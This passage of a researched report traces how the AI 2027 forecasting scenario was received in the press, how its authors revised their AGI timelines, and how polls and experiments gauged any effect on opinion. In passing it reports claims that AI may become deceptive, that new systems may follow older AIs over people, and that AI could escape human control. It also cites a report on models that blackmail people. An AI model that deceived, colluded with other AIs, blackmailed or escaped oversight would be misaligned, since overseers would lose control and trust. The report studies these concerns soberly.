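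AI Era was also still following the authors. In November 2026 the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) ran AI Era's long report on their new forecasts, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The report was much more sober than the doomsday headline of 2025. AI Era compared three ways of estimating when AI could take over AI research and warned readers that one of the most important figures was a guess. The report again left out China, but its subject this time was the speed of Anthropic's research, which involved China much less.

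### Taiwan, Austria and Argentina

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's ambassador at large for cyberspace governance and a former digital minister (Shapira, 2026), introduced AI 2027 to Taiwanese readers. In a short text in a Taiwanese speech archive, written soon after President Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, Tang said the scenario was an even hotter topic in Silicon Valley's leading companies than the tariffs were.

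Tang emphasised that AI would be very good at deception by 2027, that new systems might follow older ones instead of people, and that AI could escape human control by 2030. She worried that governments would spend money on companies hurt by the tariffs, leaving less for safety research. Her own recommendation was small, reliable models built for particular tasks.

This introduction mentions China only in connection with Kokotajlo's correct prediction of American limits on chip exports. Tang warned about governments and companies racing to outpace competitors but did not name any. Taiwan has more reason than most places to care about a contest with China over chips, and mainland censors have no power over Tang. That she still did not name China is another reason not to treat every omission of China as self-censorship.

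On another occasion Tang rejected what she called the "dominating view of AI 2027". She hoped that systems such as Community Notes, in which social media users add context to misleading posts, would improve along with AI, so that people and AI would "become superintelligence together". Even the better of AI 2027's endings gives a small committee control of superintelligence.

In July 2026, the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin presented AI 2027 as a bleak scenario in which AI companies lose control. In its introduction, the magazine connected the scenario to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and warned that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and politicians could quickly lose control. It made the scenario more concrete for European managers by adding real companies and a law they have to follow.

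The Argentine news site Perfil returned to the scenario on 14 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, in *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* ("What the day AI kills us would be like", 2026). Perfil said that the resignation had brought AI 2027 back into discussion.

These accounts stressed quite different parts of the story:

| Account | Main stress | The race |
|---|---|---|
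| AI Era, 2025 | Technical milestones and doomsday | Left out |
| Zhihu commenters | Hostility to China; whether the forecast is believable | Central |
| NetEase, 2026 | Predictions that seem to have come true | China joins the leaders |
| Tang | Deception, safety funding and small models | Between unnamed competitors |
| Industriemagazin | Loss of control and European regulation | In the introduction, with no country named |
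| Perfil | Extinction | In the introduction, with no country named |

Legislators outside the United States could also have heard about these dangers from campaigners. One such effort briefed more than 70 lawmakers, according to the title of an Alignment Forum post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. A member of parliament who talks about superintelligence after a briefing may never have heard of AI 2027, so a speech or briefing paper that named the scenario would be much better evidence of its influence.

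## The authors' changing dates and the dispute over who had been misled

AI 2027 has a year in its title, but its authors revised their own dates both before and after they published it. According to a history by AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. The early figures are rough, because the team inferred them from the chance he gave for 2040. His median fell to 2027 in late 2022 and stayed there until February 2025. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by the launch. Both men had shortened their timelines by decades before the launch, and the later changes that people argued about were only a few years.

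### What they forecast, and when

The forecasts are easy to misread because they cover several milestones and mix modes (the most likely year) with medians (the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached). The table uses "AGI" in the team's strict sense, to mean AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one that can replace its human researchers.

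| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kind of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Date in the story | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Mode | 2027 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 | 2031 |
| May 2025 | The scenario in general | Not specified | "More like 2028" | – |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | Median | End of 2029 | 2033 |
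| November 2025 | AGI | Median | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | Median | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Median | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" | 2027 | 2027 |
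| November 2026 | AGI | Chance before 2028 | Within the team's 35–65% | Within the team's 35–65% |

The April 2026 AGI dates are the January medians minus a year and a half, the approximate shift reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August 2026, the team's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Until then the authors had not agreed whether to allow for a slowdown. This change may explain some of the shift towards earlier dates, although several authors had already been ignoring slowdowns.

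### November 2025

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted on X that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now a bit longer still. He gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Three-quarters of this delay had been public for three months before anyone treated it as a scandal. Kokotajlo had said in August that his median was the end of 2029, after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had defended the scenario's arithmetic. The team counts a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so his median had moved by a year and a half between April and August, and by only another six months between August and November.

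Marcus then announced that the AI 2027 doomsday had "officially been postponed". He wrote that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, had noticed the post and was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". Those are Marcus's words, and he had disliked the scenario from the start, so they are not reliable evidence of how angry Krishnan was. They do suggest that someone in the White House besides Vance had been following AI 2027.

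Marcus went much further, claiming that the United States had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea that no sound analysis supported, and that it was rebuilding its economy around a myth. He wrote that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

The remark about Kokotajlo was narrowly correct. Someone whose median is the middle of 2030 thinks there is slightly less than an even chance of AGI by the end of 2029. But such a forecaster would normally also see a substantial chance of AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029, a possibility Marcus ruled out.

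On 22 November Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to the top of the website "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their most likely year but their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

### Had the authors promised 2027?

The website's first footnote, Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's interview with Douthat had all given a later date than 2027. In an expandable box, the authors called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

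The order of events also shows that the team did not choose an early year it didn't believe in just to frighten people. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the team finished its draft in December 2024. The team spent the next few months editing, and in February he moved his median to 2028, mainly because Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had convinced him that there was a large gap between benchmark scores and real work. The team kept 2027 even after its lead author had changed his estimate.

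A week before the November dispute, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had given a much vaguer date in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which they published with two prominent sceptics of fast AI progress. The three said they expected AI to transform the world radically "within the next decade".

A casual reader had good reason to think that the authors had committed themselves to 2027. The year was in the title and in what Kokotajlo told the New York Times on launch day, and the team later admitted that it hadn't reported its earlier median forecasts very prominently. This is a fair excuse for someone who saw a headline or a video, but a weaker one for a White House adviser on AI, who could be expected to read the first footnote.

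### Did any policy rest on it?

Marcus's charge about national policy is harder to reconcile with what the White House's AI advisers had been saying. In August 2025, three months before the dispute, David Sacks, an investor then advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025) set out Sacks's reasons in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*.

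Sacks argued that the leading companies kept overtaking one another and that their models scored about the same on benchmarks, whereas doomers had expected one model to improve itself so quickly that it left every rival behind. He also said open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, which made a monopoly less likely. He expected many small companies to build specialised products on top of general models. Finally, he said that models still needed people to give them context, prompt them and check their work, and that they were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.

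The first argument counts against AI 2027, in which OpenBrain has a clear lead. Max Harms of MIRI had made the same objection in the spring, but he still feared that AI might soon kill everyone, so a close race between companies is not reassuring by itself.

Sacks's last argument is little evidence against the scenario. AI 2027's entry for mid-2025 describes unreliable agents that bungle simple tasks, which is much like what Sacks saw. The scenario placed the intelligence explosion in 2027, so the state of AI in August 2025 couldn't show that it would not happen. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) later checked 18 months of forecasts against events. He found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

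In the summer of 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also moved towards later dates, because the year had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. It concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough well above the existing trend. Sacks was dismissing the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether, while forecasters who took it seriously were adding a year or so to their estimates.

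Krishnan's own account of American policy also did not depend on when AGI would arrive, or whether it would. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he said in September 2025 that the race was about chips, models and applications, and that America would win if most of the world used American ones.

The policy continued in the same direction after the dispute. Krishnan was instrumental in writing a December 2025 executive order that limited state regulation of AI, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*. If he had been relying on AI 2027's date, then by Marcus's account he had just been told it was worthless, yet he still helped restrict AI laws. A belief in imminent AGI therefore can't have been essential to the order.

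AI 2027 may still have had some influence. Vance had read it, and officials who define the race by market share in public may talk about superintelligence in private. But Marcus named no order, law or budget that depended on AGI arriving by 2027. His evidence was that the White House was influenced by podcasts whose hosts liked AI 2027, and that some of the scenario's talking points resembled Washington's. Vance, however, had been calling for American dominance in AI since before the scenario came out.

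The claim about the economy has a similar weakness, because investors who wanted a reason to spend money on data centres could find one in AI companies' own targets. According to eWeek, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he admitted that the company might fail.

### The newspapers in January 2026

At the end of December 2025, the team released a new forecasting model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Readers could change its assumptions on a website and see how the dates moved. The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the business magazine Inc. soon ran stories about the later dates. AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors:

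| Error | The Guardian | The Independent | Washington Post | Daily Mirror | Inc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Compared the old mode with a different kind of estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Presented Lifland's estimate as Kokotajlo's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The second error is a technical one. The newspapers compared 2027, which was a most likely year and not a median or a model output, with the kind of date the website showed when it loaded. That is the date the model gives if every assumption is set to its median value, and it can differ a good deal from the median date. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. The median for each stage is one year, so the website would show two years. But the chance that both stages are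 short is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the median for the whole project is four years.

The third error, treating the website's default settings as Kokotajlo's, made the delay look much larger. The settings were Lifland's, and he had always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*, a summary whose title closely follows the Guardian's headline, says Kokotajlo moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and suggested 2034 for superintelligence. eWeek gives the same dates. Readers who knew that the scenario had superintelligence arriving in December 2027 would see a delay of about seven years, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half, from 2028 to December 2030.

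The Guardian correctly reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI to take longer to code autonomously than he had first predicted, which is how the version in the Irish Examiner opens. The newspapers were not entirely to blame for what they got wrong. The team had noted in a corner of the website that the default dates used Lifland's settings, but the project was known mainly for Kokotajlo, and a hurried journalist would assume that its front page showed his view. The team later changed the default to his settings.

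Inc. made only one of the errors on the team's list, but its headline contains another, the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027". Even in the race ending, humanity survives until 2030. The BBC's Pidgin service had made the same mistake the summer before.

The team wrote to all the publications. Only one answered, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

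These stories did give sceptics more room than they had at the launch. eWeek quoted Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, who said AI would need far more practical skill for anything like AI 2027 to happen, and that institutions and infrastructure slow everything down. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, said nobody could simply put a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that had developed over decades.

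### Back towards 2027

The later dates did not last long. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Based on that pace alone, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, with more data, they thought the pace was about 75% of the scenario's.

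In April the authors shortened their timelines. METR's measurements showed that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he relaxed his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought such a coder would need to succeed at four in five tasks that take a person three years, but he now thought four in five tasks that take one year would be enough.

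In a rough calculation, such changes move the date by about two years. If AI starts with one-hour tasks and the task length doubles every 5.5 months, it will reach three-year tasks (about 6,000 working hours) in 69 months. If the task length doubles every four months and the goal is a one-year task, it will take 44 months. The team's model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved by about a year and a half.

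The bigger change came on 10 November 2026, almost exactly a year after the dispute with Marcus. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. It found that since October 2025 the combined test scores of the company's models had risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that AI was by then responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

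Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. They wrote that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by that month, so this time the team had badly underestimated the speed-up.

The authors then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave the summer or early autumn of 2027, and using the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in their own work gave an estimate of mid-2028. All of them now thought 2027 likely if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they called for an industry-wide pause. 凤凰网 reported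 that Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

METR's finding was less certain than these dates suggest. The same Chinese report noted that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. METR had also removed from the public version its specific evidence that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change.

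Other forecasters mostly agreed with AI 2027 about where AI was heading but disputed how soon it would get there. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who also writes as thezvi, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation, and he thought anyone who had listened to Anthropic and OpenAI should have changed their forecast months earlier.

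Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the next step, from AI research to other fields. METR had measured how far AI was speeding up AI research, which people with long timelines often grant could happen. They doubt that an excellent AI researcher would quickly become excellent at everything else, because that may require data from fields outside AI, and METR's report provides no evidence on that question. This objection is a good reason to trust the team's forecast for the AI researcher more than its 35–65% for AGI, and the team's own wide range suggests that it is also less sure about AGI.

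### Which change made the news

The general press covered the delay in the forecast, including five large British and American publications. The Irish Examiner, TechCentral.ie and eWeek also reported it. In April 2026 the forecast moved earlier, reversing more than half of the delay, but this change seems not to have drawn similar coverage. By then Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about mid-2029, roughly a year later than at the launch.

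The shorter timelines published in November got more attention, but mostly from specialists. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, covered the new forecasts for Defense One, a defence trade publication, and AI Era covered them in China. On the team's own blog, the November post drew 318 likes and 101 comments, compared with 118 and 27 for the August post.

Newspapers had good reasons to prefer the story of the delay. A postponed catastrophe makes an easy headline, while the case for the earlier date involved an index of test scores and a guess about what was driving it. By November 2026, many other alarming predictions about AI were competing for coverage, including some from the companies' own staff. Officials who might have turned the reversal into a political story also had less reason to do so because Krishnan had left the White House at the end of June, as Dawn's *White House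 AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported.

The new coverage again confused one milestone with another. Defense One reported in its headline that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", but the authors' main forecast was for an AI that could replace AI researchers. Readers who saw only that headline would think the forecast more extreme than it was, while those who had read only the January stories would still believe that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2034.

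## Whether public and expert expectations changed

In autumn 2026, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, more workers feared for their jobs than a year earlier, and several prominent forecasters expected superhuman AI sooner than they had before. AI 2027 had warned of much the same future, but so had the heads of AI companies. AI had also improved greatly, so people could have changed their expectations without hearing of the scenario.

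### How to tell

The most direct evidence would be a reader who says that AI 2027 changed their mind. Praise doesn't show this, because it can come from people who already agreed. One enthusiastic commenter on the round-up that Kokotajlo and colleagues posted in spring 2025 had shared the scenario because "it hit exactly where my head's been at for the past two years". A more useful statement would give the reader's forecast before and after reading the scenario, such as AGI in 2045 and then in 2032, and the argument that changed it.

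Polls can reveal changes in expectations that nobody reports. If AI 2027 had a large effect, answers to a poll question asked every month should jump soon after the scenario was published on 3 April 2025. But a jump that spring could also have other causes. In Washington that March, for example, Anthropic and RAND had both raised the prospect of very powerful AI.

An experiment would avoid this problem. A researcher would randomly assign people to read either AI 2027 or something unrelated, then ask both groups when they expect AGI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers would come from either the reading or chance.

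The researcher needs a large sample to rule out chance. Suppose half of the comparison group expects AGI within ten years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% among the readers, at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 390 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 55% takes about 1,560 in each. The researcher should also ask again some months later, because the effect of a gripping story can fade.

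### Experiments with other warnings

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with AI 2027, but researchers have tested other warnings about AI.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. To check that reading could change anyone's views at all, they also questioned 97 Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read frightening texts. These were excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on models that blackmail people.

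Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change:

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 147,000 to 1 for a change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | 37 to 1 for a change |
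| Whether AI will replace human workers | 7 to 1 against a change |
| Whether people will lose control of AI | Inconclusive |

The inconclusive result concerns AI 2027's central fear. The result on AI's effect on society is the most reliable, because participants answered the same question twice. They answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, so the wording may explain part of the drop. Participants also gave their second answers right after reading, and there was no comparison group that read something neutral.

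Unlike most warnings, AI 2027 gave a date, and an earlier experiment had tested whether predicted timing affects public opinion. In March 2024 Anil Menon and his co-author, Zhang, randomly assigned people to groups, three of which read short texts about when AI would threaten jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those told that breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told they were far off. They also did not demand new policies. The researchers called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

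Menon and Zhang's result is evidence against the idea that the year in AI 2027's title did much by itself to change the public's expectations. But their experiment was about jobs, not extinction. ScienceBlog also pointed out that they had not tested whether the forecasters' credibility makes a difference. AI 2027 relied heavily on Kokotajlo's record, and a long story by a former OpenAI employee may persuade people who are not persuaded by a short text with a date.

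*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test that is closer to AI 2027 in form but involved only 42 people. Some of them read a story in which China is about to hand control of its systems, including its military, to an advanced AI. Asked to decide the American response, 38% of these readers authorised a military strike. They also seemed to think international cooperation was more likely than the other participants did. If the story had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With so few people, a handful of unusual answers could have produced it. Still, the test suggests that a story about a race with China won't necessarily just make readers more hawkish, which is what Gary Marcus and SE Gyges feared.

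People who choose to hear a warning may change their minds more. In March 2026 Harvard hosted a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Before and after the event, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93%, and rose to 96%.

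This audience probably resembles AI 2027's keenest readers, who also sought out a long argument about a subject that already worried them. But there was no comparison group, and the organisers asked the second time soon after the talk.

Even a very short text can get people to say they are more worried. In a pilot experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave people material on catastrophic AI risks, which they looked at for three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal regulation. However, Wilson asked people to judge their own change, and someone who has just read a warning may say out of politeness that it worked.

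So some people who read AI 2027 or watched the 80,000 Hours film probably came away more worried about AI, at least for a while. None of these studies shows how long such a change lasts.

### How many readers it takes to move a poll

AI 2027's website had roughly a million visitors in its first weeks. Even if all of them were American adults, they would make up only about 0.4% of the country's approximately 270 million adults, or about eight people in a poll of 2,140. The 5 million users counted for the whole of 2025 would be about 40 people in the same poll.

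About 8 million American adults would have to change their answer to raise a national poll result by three percentage points. If one in five people who encountered AI 2027 changed their answer, it would have to reach 40 million Americans. The film had only about 10 million views worldwide by March 2026, so any wide effect on American opinion had to come through newspapers, television, podcasts and conversation, where people mostly heard a date and a prediction of doom.

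### What Americans told pollsters

AI 2027 predicted that the public would react very little. It forecast that in 2027 only 4% of Americans would name AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, even though AI would by then be an expert hacker. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended this number after the launch. They thought AI's scariest abilities would stay secret, and pointed out that climate change, which worries a lot of people, had just scored 1%.

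Gallup does not list AI separately. The closest category is "advancement of computers/technology", and Gallup (2025), Gallup (2026) and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* give its share before and after publication:

| Month | Share naming computers or technology |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | None |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | Rounds to 0% |
| January to March 2026 | Rounds to 0% |
| April 2026 | 1% |
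| May to July 2026 | Rounds to 0% |
| August and September 2026 | 1% or less |

Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July 2026, so a share that rounds to zero means about five people at most. The authors' 4% would be 48 people.

AI 2027 did not make AI a leading national worry, but by September 2026 neither had anything else, including the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company leaders. Gallup's question about the top U.S. problem sets too high a bar to detect a moderate influence, because someone who worries a good deal about AI can still think that inflation or the government is a bigger problem. Gallup's *Is Gov't Itself the Top U.S. Problem?* shows that only five problems were named by at least 5% of respondents in March 2025. Forecasters also expected few people to name technology. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*,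 the estimate for the technology category at the end of 2025 was 1.15%.

Questions directly about technology are more sensitive to changes in expectations. Gallup regularly asks workers whether they worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% did, up seven points from a year earlier.

Both of those readings came after AI 2027, so the rise cannot show a break in April 2025. Its timing also makes the scenario a less obvious cause. Press attention to AI 2027 peaked in spring and summer 2025, the headlines hardly mentioned jobs, and in January 2026 newspapers reported that its authors now expected the danger to come later. Meanwhile, workers had better reasons to worry about their jobs, because AI was taking over the coding at leading companies and Citrini's story about mass unemployment had shaken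 Wall Street.

The broadest measure of unease is from the end of September 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) described a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent said that AI was developing too quickly in the United States (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% said too slowly.

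About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Losing that control is the worry closest to AI 2027's plot, and Democrats and Republicans largely shared it. But AP-NORC published no earlier answers to these questions with the poll, so it doesn't show how much, if at all, the 64% figure had changed since March 2025, the month before AI 2027 was published.

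The poll's timing suggests other influences. AP-NORC's interviewers began about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning had alarmed Congress and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly about the dangers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentioned the companies' calls for a slowdown and the role of data centres in election campaigns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the article, mainly feared a stream of self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway. In the poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep control of AI.

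Some of the hostility also predated AI 2027. Within weeks of the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that OpenAI's approval rating was already −24, and they expected it to fall further as people lost their jobs.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that real incidents convince people who are unconvinced by forecasts. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of tests by a firm that studies responses to political messages. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and participants tended to see talk of future dangers as conjecture. For the second round, the researchers replaced the names with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face, which worked much better and horrified many participants.

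The researchers changed the script between rounds, and focus groups are not a representative sample. But the result fits what happened in Congress, where members also responded more to real events than to the scenario. Most participants had not heard of the attack before, so it can't explain their existing views on AI. Their unfamiliarity with it does show that even news much more spectacular than AI 2027 reaches the public slowly.

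### Experts before and after

AI 2027 could reach experts much more easily than the public, because experts are few and read the same newsletters. Within two weeks of its publication, Jack Clark assumed that most of his readers already knew the scenario. But experts' expectations had changed a great deal before AI 2027 existed.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It had asked similar questions in 2022, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

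| Milestone | 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task without help | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

A year and a half before AI 2027 was published, researchers had moved their expected date for the first milestone 13 years earlier. AI 2027 places this milestone in December 2027. Few of the researchers shared Kokotajlo's expectation, but in 2023 they already gave about a 10% chance that AI would reach the milestone by then.

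The two rows also show how much wording matters. Machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, yet the researchers' dates for the two differ by 69 years. Someone who compared a survey from before AI 2027 with a differently worded one from after it could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in expectations.

Critics have also accused this survey of bias. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the doomers' point of view. If researchers who agreed with him also stayed away, the survey would overstate how worried researchers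 are. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but sceptics may still have been less likely to answer. The criticism is mostly about the extinction questions and casts less doubt on the forecast dates.

In the summer after AI 2027 came out, the forecasters most familiar with its argument, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Redwood Research, all pushed their predicted dates back in response to the pace of AI progress. An influential scenario should have led specialists to predict earlier dates.

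Forecasts made in late 2026 gave much earlier dates. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to the Croxton article that reported the AI 2027 authors' new dates. In October, the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and had said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". A month later, the news site Digg reported that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

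These forecasts are about different levels of AI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Legg's "minimal" version is presumably easier to reach, and Sentinel's superhuman AI is harder. The forecasts don't show a consensus on a date, but they all predict very capable AI within a few years.

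AI 2027 probably did not cause any of these forecasts. Hassabis and Legg help run a company that builds such systems and can see what its unreleased models do. Sentinel changed its forecast in the same period as METR's study of Anthropic, which was the main evidence for the AI 2027 authors' own revision. When several forecasters change their minds after the same measurements, the measurements are the simplest explanation. The forecasters also read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that many independent estimates would be.

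The scenario had a more noticeable effect on what forecasters argue about. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, disagreed with its odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but used its term for the milestone. However, people had discussed automated AI research long before AI 2027, and AI companies had already made it a public goal.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast had helped to launch AI 2027, published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) wrote in his introduction that he had expected a debate but that the two agreed much more than he had thought they would.

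They differed most on the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil said the disagreement was about whether better software alone could keep research accelerating. In that scenario, AI researchers with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data learn to use both efficiently enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be confident in this, and gave it a 10–20% chance of happening in the three years after the conversation.

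Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He thought research would then probably speed up a lot, and that present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, would soon disappear. Patel had opened by saying that Kokotajlo expected AI to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control of AI in that time unless companies slowed down substantially, but that he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead.

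Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference in their probabilities was not huge. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so by Bayes' rule he would move to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an intelligence explosion as in one that isn't. Starting from 10%, the lower end of his range, he would need evidence nine times as likely. A year of very fast or disappointing progress might be enough to bring their estimates together.

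Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree much more about the longer term. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course" expects superintelligence in 2027.

Erdil was sceptical of AI 2027 but took its central event seriously, giving it a one-in-five chance of happening before 2029. When he explained that estimate, he pointed to the evidence about research and did not credit the scenario. Both men wanted a plan for a world that AI might transform, and both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. Patel titled one part of the conversation "People are in denial about how good AI already is". If that is right, the public had still not caught up with the specialists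 nearly twenty months after AI 2027 was published.

### Fast progress without superintelligence

Some sceptics now accept much of what AI 2027 says about the technology but still reject its conclusion. On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project published its shorter timelines, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the prospect that it would automate AI research.

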